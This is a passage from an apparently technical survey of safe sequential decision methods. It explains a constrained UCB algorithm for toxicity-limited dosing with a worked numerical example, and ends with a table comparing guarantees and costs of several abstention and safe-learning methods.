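Since $\omega$ is unknown, Dragazis and Pacchiano replace $x^\top\omega$ with its highest value over a confidence ellipsoid, which is the estimated toxicity plus the width. They also replace the unknown benefit with its highest value over a second ellipsoid. Their algorithm, High-Probability Constrained UCB, uses a pessimistic estimate of harm and an optimistic estimate of benefit. The optimistic estimate makes the algorithm more likely to try treatments whose benefit is uncertain.

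Suppose that $g(a) = a$, $L = 1$, $R = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and that a patient has an estimated toxicity of 0.8 at the full dose with a width of 0.3. The noise term is 0.49, so the largest permitted dose is

$$\frac{1}{0.8 + 0.3 + 0.49} = 0.63.$$

If more data reduced the width to zero without changing the estimate, the dose would rise to 0.78. It would stay below the full dose because the patient's response would still vary. A rule that limited only the *expected* toxicity would give the full dose, and with normally distributed noise the toxicity would then exceed the limit 16% of the time.

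This guarantee holds for each patient separately, so about one patient in twenty may still exceed the limit. To cover 1,000 patients together, the doctor could divide $\delta$ by 1,000. The dose in the example would then fall from 0.63 to 0.50.

An adversary may choose the contexts here, and the loss of benefit compared with the best safe doses still grows only like $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. This is possible because the noise shrinks along with the dose, so any positive dose, however small, provides as much information about $\omega$ as a large one. The clinic in the testing problem cannot make a partial prediction that reduces the risk to a patient and still provides information.

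### The methods compared

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | Exact tests, logistic labels, independent patients from one distribution, $p^* > 0$ | Error share at most $\alpha$ in every round, with probability $1-\delta$ | Excess tests of order $\sqrt T$ |
| Conservative Hull-based Classifier | Noise-free labels, convex regions, independent cases | No errors | Expert calls of order $\log^d T$ |
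| VUE | A finite list of classifiers | A limit on total mistakes, of order $K\log K/p$ | About $pT$ more abstentions than the best error-free classifier |
| Probably approximately correct labels | The whole dataset in advance, expert labels for a random sample | Error share of the finished dataset at most $\alpha$, with probability $1-\delta$ | The sample, plus expert labels for all items above the uncertainty threshold |
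| Class-conditional regions | Independent training cases, all with labels | Error rate for each class close to its own limit | Extra abstention of order $\sqrt{D/n}$ |
| High-Probability Constrained UCB | Linear benefit and toxicity, known effect of the dose, sub-Gaussian noise | Each patient's toxicity within the limit, with probability $1-\delta$ | Lost benefit of order $d\sqrt T$ |
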